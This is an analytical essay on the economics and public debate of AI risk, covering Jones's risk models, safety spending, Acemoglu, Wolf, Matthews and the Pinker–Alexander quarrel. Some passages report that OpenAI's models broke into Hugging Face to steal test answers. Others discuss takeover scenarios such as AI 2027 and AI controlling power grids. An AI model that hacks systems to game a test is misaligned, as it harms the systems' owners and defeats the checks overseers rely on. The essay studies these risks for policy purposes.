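When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth does. It raises well-being from 6 to 7, so a risk of up to one in seven, about 14 per cent, would be worth taking if the alternative were stagnation. But ordinary growth would also bring people close to 7 eventually. Even though Jones gives later years less weight, ordinary growth supplies half the gain on his figures, so the highest risk worth taking falls to 7.1 per cent.

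With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. That is a good reason to give more weight to the lower rows of the table, though it doesn't show which of them is right.

Growth does much more for the poor, so Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to risk catastrophe for it. By this reasoning, a billionaire investor should be more frightened of AI than a farm labourer in a poor country, but in practice a few very rich companies are deciding for both.

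### What longer lives add

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than greater wealth does. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent, halving the death rate raises that risk from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. An extra year of life adds the whole value of being alive, whereas extra consumption only slightly improves a year that people would have had anyway. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

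In this model, accelerationists have a strong argument when they cite medical advances but a weak one when they cite wealth. Andreessen cites both, writing of people who will die if AI is slowed and of endless growth. The model also shows how two people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do if they expect different benefits from AI. Noah Smith guessed that AI-enabled bioterrorism had a 10 per cent chance of bringing down civilisation. If that meant extinction, and γ were 2, the risk would be too high for an AI that only made people rich, but well worth taking for one that doubled their lifespans.

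However, Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Hardly anyone in the present debate wants to give up AI's cures for ever, and if the cures would still come after a delay, waiting would lose only the benefits of the years in between. In the table's case where γ is 2 and AI brings both infinite consumption and longer lives, a 30 per cent risk of extinction is worth taking if the alternative is no AI at all. But by the same equations, waiting one year would reduce the value of the future by only about 0.7 per cent, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. Jones himself says that it may be best to wait until people can make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends his model, includes pauses among the choices. After its calculations were corrected in August 2025, pausing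 was best under some of its assumptions.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does so, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. The figure is this high because the calculation adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so the larger population that lower death rates produce counts as an improvement. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has no reason to accept the figure.

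Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he acknowledges that their view would lower the limits.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, people can take the risk or refuse it, but they can't pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers how much reducing it would be worth. Jones writes that he first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but then found a comparison in Covid. He estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of its annual output, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a roughly 0.3 per cent risk of death. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI is at least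 as large.

Jones's main estimate assumes that a life is worth $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, removing it could justify spending about 5 per cent of output every year. Jones then builds a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

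One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, more than 3,000 times the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for the federal office that tests AI models. The $300 billion should not be taken as a budget. Removing a risk may be worth $100,000 a person even if nobody knows how to remove it, and Jones says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. Perhaps 50 people study how to verify agreements, and their field could not sensibly absorb hundreds of billions of dollars next year. But even if the $300 billion figure is a hundred times too large, it would still justify far more public money than the institute has asked for.

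A growth advocate can accept this argument much more easily than Smith's, because it holds even when the danger is 1 per cent and counts only people who are alive now. It also supports spending on safety without showing that governments should slow AI down.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting to learn

Extinction is the only harm in Jones's models. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, and Todd Lensman, then a graduate student there, model a technology, such as generative AI, that can raise productivity in many sectors but that people can also misuse. Society doesn't know at the start how much damage the technology will do, but learns more over time.

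Acemoglu and Lensman call the best path for adopting AI "gradual and convex", meaning that adoption should begin slowly and then speed up. Suppose a hospital could hand over its diagnoses to an AI now or in three years. If it waits and the AI proves safe, it has lost three years of better diagnoses. If it adopts the AI now and the AI proves harmful, it may already have lost the doctors who could have taken the work back. The loss from waiting stops growing once the hospital adopts the AI, but some of the damage from adopting too early is permanent, which is why adoption should begin slowly. It should then speed up because people have better reason to trust the technology as years pass without a disaster.

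Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do grows in proportion to its productivity. This is the reverse of what one would expect, and of what accelerationists generally think. Suppose two technologies would each add $1 billion to output this year, but one improves by 5 per cent a year and the other by 20 per cent. After ten years, the slower one is 1.6 times as productive as it was and the faster one 6.2 times, and the damage each could do has grown by the same factor. Adopting either one now adds the same $1 billion this year, but adopting the faster one risks committing society to nearly four times as much damage later. The faster one could also bring greater benefits, but society can still get most of those if it waits to learn more. The version published in 2024 adds the condition that the damage must be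 large as well as proportional to productivity.

Private firms adopt such a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on AI would slow them down, but a uniform tax would apply equally to video-game studios and hospitals. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively concluded that a tax on machine learning might work best alongside restrictions in particular sectors.

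Acemoglu and Lensman's argument has the same structure as Dean Ball's argument for delaying regulation, except that they worry about irreversible uses of AI and he worries about irreversible rules. Which argument is stronger in a particular case depends on whether the rule or the use of AI would be harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a tax fairly easily, so Ball's objection is weaker against a tax than against a permanent international agency.

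The model gives little support to pacing, though, because it concerns the use of AI, not the development of stronger systems. The Institute for Progress wants companies to be free to move computing power from research into wider use, so a strict follower of Acemoglu and Lensman might object to half of its plan. Slow adoption can also slow learning, because people discover many of a technology's faults by using it. If hardly anyone uses it, people may know little more after five years of waiting.

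### What "We Must Act Now" asks for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names its organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. In the text reprinted in Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026), the signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say it could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people.

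The signatories do not say what those guardrails should be, who should build them or what they should cost. This helps explain how the statement attracted people as different as Joseph Stiglitz, a prominent critic of free markets, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed it but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it was "too weak" because it set out no principle for governments to follow. He wanted companies to design AI to help workers rather than replace them.

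The clearest part of the statement is its request for more research, which economists need. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from a month earlier, in which half expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Economists also disagree about which jobs AI affects. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI and found that they differed most for the jobs that people most often call threatened, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

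The statement does not mention extinction, engineered viruses or loss of control, so a signature is evidence that someone takes AI's economic effects seriously, not that they fear a catastrophe. The two worries can rest on opposite expectations. An AI that replaces millions of office workers has to be reliable and do what employers want, while people who fear loss of control expect that very capable AI may stop doing what anyone wants. The two worries also need different policies. Retraining or unemployment insurance would not stop a virus, and moving computing power from AI research to customers might reduce the danger of runaway self-improvement but eliminate jobs sooner.

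The timing also separates this statement from the employees' letter later that month. The economists published three days before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so news of it cannot have prompted them to sign.

### Acemoglu raises his estimates a little

Acemoglu's signature drew attention because he had long doubted that AI would do much for the economy. His 2024 paper estimated that it would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. In April 2026, *A IA não está entregando produtividade* (Kaufman, 2026) still described him as believing that AI was not yet improving productivity.

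When the economists' statement came out, he told Guggenheim that the advances of late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple mental work. He now thought AI could "definitely" do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and said the disruption would be "huge". He still rejected Dario Amodei's forecast that AI agents would do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

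On 15 July, Tyler Cowen, an economist who still opposes slowing AI, pressed Acemoglu on his 2024 estimate in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". He said the models had advanced faster than he had expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He thought agents might speed this up. Ready-made products for smaller firms within two or three years would make a big difference, he said, but he expected slower progress. Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu replied that he wished it would, but predicted only a year or two of very rapid growth in the decade to 2034.

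Acemoglu has changed his mind about the models, but much less about the economy. He expects modest productivity gains and huge disruption from AI, and the two are compatible. If a company replaces its clerks with software that is only slightly cheaper, output per dollar hardly rises, but the clerks still lose their jobs. Acemoglu told Cowen that he was not against automation. He thinks it brings widely shared prosperity only when technology also creates new tasks for people, and he fears that AI companies will concentrate on automation and neglect those tasks.

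He has also asked for much the same kind of AI for about ten years, one that gives workers better information and lets them do more difficult work. He told Cowen that he did not want a regulator deciding which AI was good for workers, and that entrepreneurs had to change their aims, with public policy in "a supporting role". This is gentler than the taxes and restrictions in his work with Lensman, though that work was about misuse, not employment. He had already made a case for gradual adoption in 2023, so he is a poor example of a sceptic who came round to regulation. The reasons he gave in July 2026 concerned work, wages and the concentration of power, not human extinction.

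### Martin Wolf moves from regulation to slower innovation

Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, worries about both jobs and catastrophe. In January 2025, after the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, he wrote in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (Wolf, 2025) that no country would monopolise the new technology, and that the big question was what advancing machine intelligence meant for everyone. The title suggests adapting to AI rather than restraining it.

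By June 2026 Wolf wanted governments to restrain AI. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he proposed a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China. He feared that people might let machines think for them, that nobody might answer for what an AI did in charge of a company or an army, and that somebody might use AI to disable the computer systems on which daily life depends or to design lethal pathogens (translated in the Brazilian newspaper Valor as *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA*, 2026). He concluded that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, but that they would in all probability fail.

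A week later, in *We have to manage the AI revolution*, Wolf described the regulation he had in mind. He wanted companies to test new AI before releasing it, as drug companies test medicines, and he wanted owners, managers and officials to face civil and criminal penalties for the damage it causes. He argued that both rules should apply worldwide, ideally under an agreement led by the United States and China, and that governments should share out a good part of the extra wealth. He was less sure about jobs than about the need to prepare. He cited an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3 per cent of the world's workers are in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and accepted that people had good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid upheaval. But he wrote that "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency", which is close to the reasoning behind Jones's estimate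 of what to spend on safety.

On 21 September he went further. *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), which The Irish Times published, describes slowing innovation, in the summary under its headline, as practically and politically hard but "the right decision". The rules he had proposed in June would let a company continue its research at full speed as long as it tested the results before selling them, whereas slowing innovation means giving up some progress and perhaps some growth. In June he had quoted Anthropic's remark that slower development would probably be a good thing, but mainly to show that even a leading AI company was afraid.

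Between Wolf's June and September columns, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published their letter on pacing, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Any of these may have influenced Wolf. But he had already described AI as dangerous, and named lethal pathogens among the dangers, before these events, so they are more likely to have changed the remedy he supports than to have caused his fear.

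## Dylan Matthews and Steven Pinker: does being right about AI's progress make the warnings credible?

Daron Acemoglu revised his view of AI because the models had improved faster than he expected. The journalist Dylan Matthews saw that people he had once dismissed had predicted this progress, so he decided to take their other predictions more seriously too. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who underestimated the progress, still thinks that most stories about AI exterminating humanity are absurd. Matthews's and Pinker's responses raise the question of whether foreseeing what AI would be able to do makes someone a good judge of how dangerous it is.

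### What Matthews got wrong in 2015

In 2015 Matthews, then a writer at Vox, thought of effective altruists mainly as people who paid for mosquito nets and campaigned for better treatment of hens. That summer he went to one of their conferences, where most of the conversations were about AI. The main panel included Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Matthews feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for poor people and animals. He said so in an article that most of the effective altruists he knew thought was very bad. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the reply Matthews found most persuasive, but it did not change his mind.

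Eleven years later, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He recalled three people he had met at the conference who had staked their careers on a technology he had not taken seriously. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and then co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety.

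Matthews blames two habits of thought for his earlier scepticism. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these groups are worse at prediction than he supposed, or have less reason to try. He also disliked anything that resembled "futurism". He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but imagining a machine that outsmarted people required too many leaps.

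Matthews didn't really need to give up the first habit, because many leading computer scientists did sign a joint statement about extinction in 2023. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Someone who still used Matthews's test from 2015 would have grounds to worry by now. Matthews instead moved his trust from institutions to what he calls "this specific community of people", though he admits that this is a blunt rule and that its members disagree about a great deal.

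Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds AI safety work and which he had profiled as a reporter. The job gives him a reason to think well of the field, though he may equally have taken it because he had already changed his mind. Readers can check the forecasts he cites for themselves.

### The forecasts he credits

At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came from the effective altruist world, made predictions about AI in 2025. Matthews calls these "very, very accurate" and says their main error was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. He also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* surprised many readers by how fast it expected AI to grow. Aschenbrenner had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote,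 investment was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion, a quarter to a third more.

Matthews draws a fairly modest conclusion from this. He says he is now extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He still doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert any time soon. He compares the people who make such predictions to Edward Keenan, a historian whom others could call crazy but whom nobody who knew the subject could call a fool. Keenan argued that the collectivisation of Russian farming mattered far more than the Bolshevik Revolution.

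Matthews also says that his mistake wasn't a failure to adopt these people's exact view of AI's dangers, since they disagreed about the dangers among themselves. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or call for any law. He has changed his mind about how capable AI would become and whom to listen to, so he is a former sceptic, but this essay doesn't show that he supports regulation.

### From capability to danger

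Other people draw a stronger conclusion from the same record. Set out in full, their argument goes like this:

1. For years a small community predicted that AI would become very capable, and soon, while most experts and institutions ignored them.
2. AI has become very capable, about as fast as they predicted or faster.
3. People who are right about a hard subject when nearly everyone else is wrong probably have good judgement about that subject.
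4. Many of the same people think that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity.
5. So their warning is probably sound, or at least much likelier to be sound than outsiders assumed.

The facts about AI's progress are solid, but Matthews chose his forecasters after seeing who had done well. He mentions one group that did badly, the Extropians, an earlier set of futurists. A proper test would collect everyone's predictions in advance and count the misses too, as some forecasting studies do.

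It is harder to know whether good judgement about AI's capabilities carries over to its dangers, but a more capable AI is more dangerous either way. Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic gave AI a 5 per cent chance of matching human experts within her lifetime, and a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it did. Her overall estimate of catastrophe was 0.5 per cent. If by 2026 she has raised the first figure to 90 per cent, her overall estimate is 9 per cent, eighteen times what it was, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous a capable AI would be. Much of what looks like deference to the safety community could be people revising their forecasts of AI's capabilities in this way.

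The record is much less useful for deciding whether her other number, the 10 per cent, should be 1 or 50. Accelerationists also foresaw very capable AI. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that humanity was poised for an "intelligence takeoff", and Dean Ball predicted in 2025 that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, which it did a year later. Andreessen thinks slowing AI would kill people, and Ball thinks AI will probably go extraordinarily well if people take moderate care. Foresight about capability doesn't make someone an authority on danger, because the people who had it contradict one another about the danger. It distinguishes those who took AI seriously from those who thought it would fizzle out, but it doesn't show which of the people who took AI seriously are right about the risk.

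The two kinds of forecast also rest on different evidence. Someone who predicts next year's models can extend trends in computing power and test scores, and finds out within months whether the prediction was right. A prediction about AI takeover depends on what aims a future system will have, whether its makers will notice anything wrong and whether they can stop it, and there are no trend lines for any of these. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, when more eminent physicists thought the idea was nonsense. After 1945 he feared that an uncontrolled arms race would end in nuclear war. The arms race happened, but so far it has not led to nuclear war. Szilard was right about the physics, but it is still hard to say whether he overestimated the danger or whether the world was lucky and took some precautions because people like him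 were frightened.

A few warnings about danger are specific enough to check against events. Safety researchers had argued for years that a system trained to get a good result would find unintended ways of getting it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, which closely matches that prediction. This is better evidence for the warnings than correct forecasts about revenue. It doesn't establish a risk of extinction, because a model can cheat persistently and still be nowhere near able to run the world.

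Forecasts of disaster with dates attached are rarer. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one from Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary people's lives within a year, by killing or enslaving them or through side effects such as a major war. Even this forecast will be hard to score, because a disaster may leave few people to judge it and a quiet year is only weak evidence against it. Suppose one person puts the chance of such a disaster at 20 per cent a year and another puts it at 1 per cent. A quiet year has an 80 per cent chance on the first view and a 99 per cent chance on the second, so it should lower the odds in favour of the alarmed forecaster by only about a fifth. If both repeated their forecasts for five years and nothing happened, the odds would fall to about a third of where they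 began.

For this reason critics complain that the warnings are not really predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and their critics tell them it will destroy the world. They also write that there is "no standard argument to respond to", since no single text unifies the safety community. If members of that community fear different things for different reasons, then some members' track record of predicting test scores does not make all of the fears credible.

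Some readers of Matthews's essay accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but still wondered what good it had done. One argued that companies would have studied their models' inner workings anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Another thought it plausible that early safety enthusiasts had started the AI race sooner by helping to launch the laboratories. Both points are reasons to judge the community's proposed remedies separately from its predictions, since people who foresee a problem can still make it worse, but neither shows that the danger is small.

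The record supports roughly the conclusion Matthews draws from it. It is a good reason to read these people's arguments about danger carefully, but not to accept their conclusion without considering the arguments.

### Pinker's opposite inference

Pinker has long drawn the opposite lesson from past predictions. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) answered several arguments he was making at the time: that people had often predicted disasters that never came, that worrying about AI would waste resources, and that repeated talk of doom does psychological harm. Freitas-Groff replied that earlier mistakes cannot justify ignoring every later warning, and that the argument about waste simply assumes the risk isn't serious, since spending money on a serious risk isn't a waste.

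Another problem with counting failed prophecies of extinction is that nobody would be here to count them if one had come true. The count would be the same whether humanity had always been safe or had narrowly escaped extinction several times. Pinker's argument is stronger for smaller disasters, such as famines and wars, because survivors can record the predictions that came true.

By 2023 Pinker was attacking the method behind the warnings as well as their record. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that discussions of AI extinction were "unmoored" from biology, psychology, history and real AI. He thought they started with a couple of assumptions and then built "a chain of abstract reasoning" by adding one dubious assumption after another. Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage, called it harsh but said his own view was not far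 from it.

An argument that depends on many uncertain steps does weaken quickly. If five steps are each 50 per cent likely, the conclusion is only 3 per cent likely. But if each step is 80 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 33 per cent likely, which would be terrifying. So we can't judge much from the number of steps without estimating how likely each one is. A catastrophe that could happen in several different ways is also more likely than any single account of how it would happen.

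Pinker has made at least one person less alarmed about AI. The political commentator Richard Hanania, who had been writing about whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, said that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had changed his views "quite a bit".

### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reward clever put-downs and prove nothing, and he restated his case. He praised Alexander warmly but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses people's bodies as raw material.

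Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable.

Pinker's first argument is about the nature of intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Whatever it is good at, he argues, it can know about the world only what somebody has learned by observation and experiment. In his view, doomers instead treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in a superintelligence that knows everything.

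Alexander answered that he only needs the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the models to pass human beings at some point. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no good reason why that would happen just below the human level. He added that using a single word for intelligence is less naive than Pinker suggests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across species of primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

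The evidence about AI models is weaker than it looks, because any two things that improve over the years will correlate, as a growing child's height and vocabulary do. It doesn't show that one underlying faculty drives all of an AI's skills. But Alexander's argument only requires that the skills rise together, for whatever reason, and on the whole they have.

The point about experiments is harder to answer. Like Ball's argument about rivers, it gives a reason to expect some kinds of progress to be slow. But it doesn't imply that AI will stop at the human level, since people have to wait for their experiments too. A system that ran more and better experiments than people do would surpass human abilities without being omniscient.

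### Three forecasts, 2019 to 2023

Alexander's most damaging material is a list of Pinker's past expectations about AI. He dates the earliest example to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, a model that could barely write a coherent story. As Alexander reads him, Pinker already found it implausible then that AI would get much more intelligent.

In 2022 Alexander and Pinker took part in a long argument, hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, about whether bigger language models would be better. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions a small child could answer, such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and somebody adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and by the time of the letters an unreleased OpenAI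 model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

In a 2023 interview with Harvard's own newspaper, Pinker pointed out that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially," he said. METR has since found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, in the strict sense.

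Alexander exaggerates a little when he says that Pinker seemed at each stage to think AI could not improve, because doubting exponential improvement is different from denying any improvement. Still, each of Pinker's errors underestimated how much AI would progress, and Alexander turned out to be right on that question.

Anyone who thinks correct forecasts of AI's capabilities are weak evidence about its danger should think the same of incorrect ones, including Pinker's. His failed forecasts seriously weaken his argument about intelligence, because he relied on that picture of the mind to make them. They do much less to weaken his doubts about what an AI would want, or how it could survive without people. In an old essay, quoted on a page of extracts called *Steven Pinker*, Alexander himself told people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI to evaluate his ideas one at a time, comparing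 him to "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas".

### Motives, power stations and probabilities

Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It opens by quoting the grimmest passage of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In the passage, an AI covers the prairies with factories, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away.

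This is a bit unfair. The passage he quotes puts the killing in the middle of 2030. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI's great leap in ability, and Pinker himself notes that their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2026, according to wennerberg, the group still expected an AI that could do the work of a laboratory's researchers in 2027. Pinker is right that a story with so many details will almost certainly not happen as told, but Alexander's belief that AI may well kill everyone doesn't depend on the drones.

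One of Pinker's oldest objections is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and he was still being asked about it on a podcast four days later (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*). He argues that people evolved to want power because ambitious ancestors had more descendants, and that nobody needs to build that urge into a tool. This is a good answer to the fear of resentful robots seen in films, but most safety researchers worry instead that a system with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. The models that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of a drive to dominate and were trying to get past a company's defences in order to pass a test.

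Robbins (2026) identifies another disagreement in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written as a letter from the novelist. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce protects against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that production themselves. Noah Smith shares Pinker's assumption about the next few years, and over that period it seems right. It becomes less reassuring as companies put AI in charge of more factories and power grids, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. Whether the protection lasts then depends on what people choose, and knowing a great deal about AI doesn't help much in predicting that.

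Robbins also quotes Pinker's remark that estimates of the chance of extinction are "moods with decimal points". By Pinker's account, Alexander has put that chance at one in five and, another time, at one in three. That difference can change the decision about whether to build an AI. In Charles Jones's model, with his middle assumption about how much people value extra wealth, an AI that brought rapid growth and doubled lifespans would be worth building at up to a 29 per cent risk of extinction. Alexander's lower figure is below that limit and his higher one is above it, so his estimates are too loose to settle the decision. But dropping the estimates would not help, because anyone who decides whether to build the AI is acting on one, even if they don't state it. If Pinker thinks the risk is close to zero, he has to justify that estimate too.

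### What Pinker accepts

Pinker does not deny that AI is dangerous. His September letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive", and in November he distinguished AI safety, which he takes seriously, from AI doom, which he doesn't. That month he also signed a public statement calling Anthropic an unsafe company. But he was still arguing against the extinction estimates at the end of November, and the events of the summer do not seem to have changed his mind about them.

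Robbins jokes that Alexander and Pinker wrote at enormous length while agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They do agree, but less than the joke suggests. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and if research on controlling AI falls short, he sees a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds as the alternative. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm.

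Liability was one of the parts of SB 1047 that Ball thought premature, and Wiener left it out of SB 53. So Pinker, who finds the doomers preposterous, may want more from AI companies on this point than the legislature was willing to require. But liability works best against harms that a court can put a dollar value on and a company can afford to pay for. If OpenAI had to pay for every break-in by its models, it would test them more carefully. Liability adds much less protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and none against one that killed everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

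## AI company leaders and the White House: from light regulation to calls for limits

Steven Pinker would make AI companies pay for harm after it occurs, but by late 2026 the leaders of the largest companies were asking for limits that would apply beforehand. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to stop companies, including his own, from training a dangerous model. The same day Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had once told senators that government approval of new models would be "disastrous", called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes. President Trump's administration showed little interest in such limits, and many critics doubted that the companies really wanted them.

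### Altman's three positions

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He suggested a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, before a committee whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted as few rules as possible. He said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed the government's approval to release powerful models. This was a rejection of his own earlier proposal for licences, which are a form of approval. He still accepted some regulation, provided it did not slow the companies down.

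Amodei's third position dates from 12 September 2026, when he published an essay calling for slower development. The heads of the three rival laboratories endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Elon Musk, whose company had not taken part in the employees' letter in July, wrote "Dario is right".

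The improvement in the models and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own systems could explain why Altman changed his mind between 2025 and 2026, but not why he had moved away from regulation between 2023 and 2025. The models also became far more capable in those years, so if their capability had driven his views, he would have asked for more regulation in 2025. Over the same period, a new administration that opposed regulation took office and Chinese companies became stronger competitors. This history is a reason to give his latest position less weight than Amodei's, which has been steadier.

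In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that there should be limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Their main reason, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold of capability. If a government judged whether they were, this would be much the same approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025.

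In a short commentary on the memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He notes that Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as a way of measuring progress. Perplexity ordinarily measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next word about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. More capable models tend to score lower, but the score doesn't show whether a model would help a terrorist or break out of a test. Downes is a little harsh, because a duty to prove safety before going further would be a real limit if somebody enforced it. But a company can easily support "evolving limits" that have no number and no named enforcer.

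### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

Amodei already supported regulation. He had asked the Senate for it in 2023, and in 2025 he publicly fought an attempt to stop states from passing AI laws. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes his long warning from January 2026, in which he also wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors by itself. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

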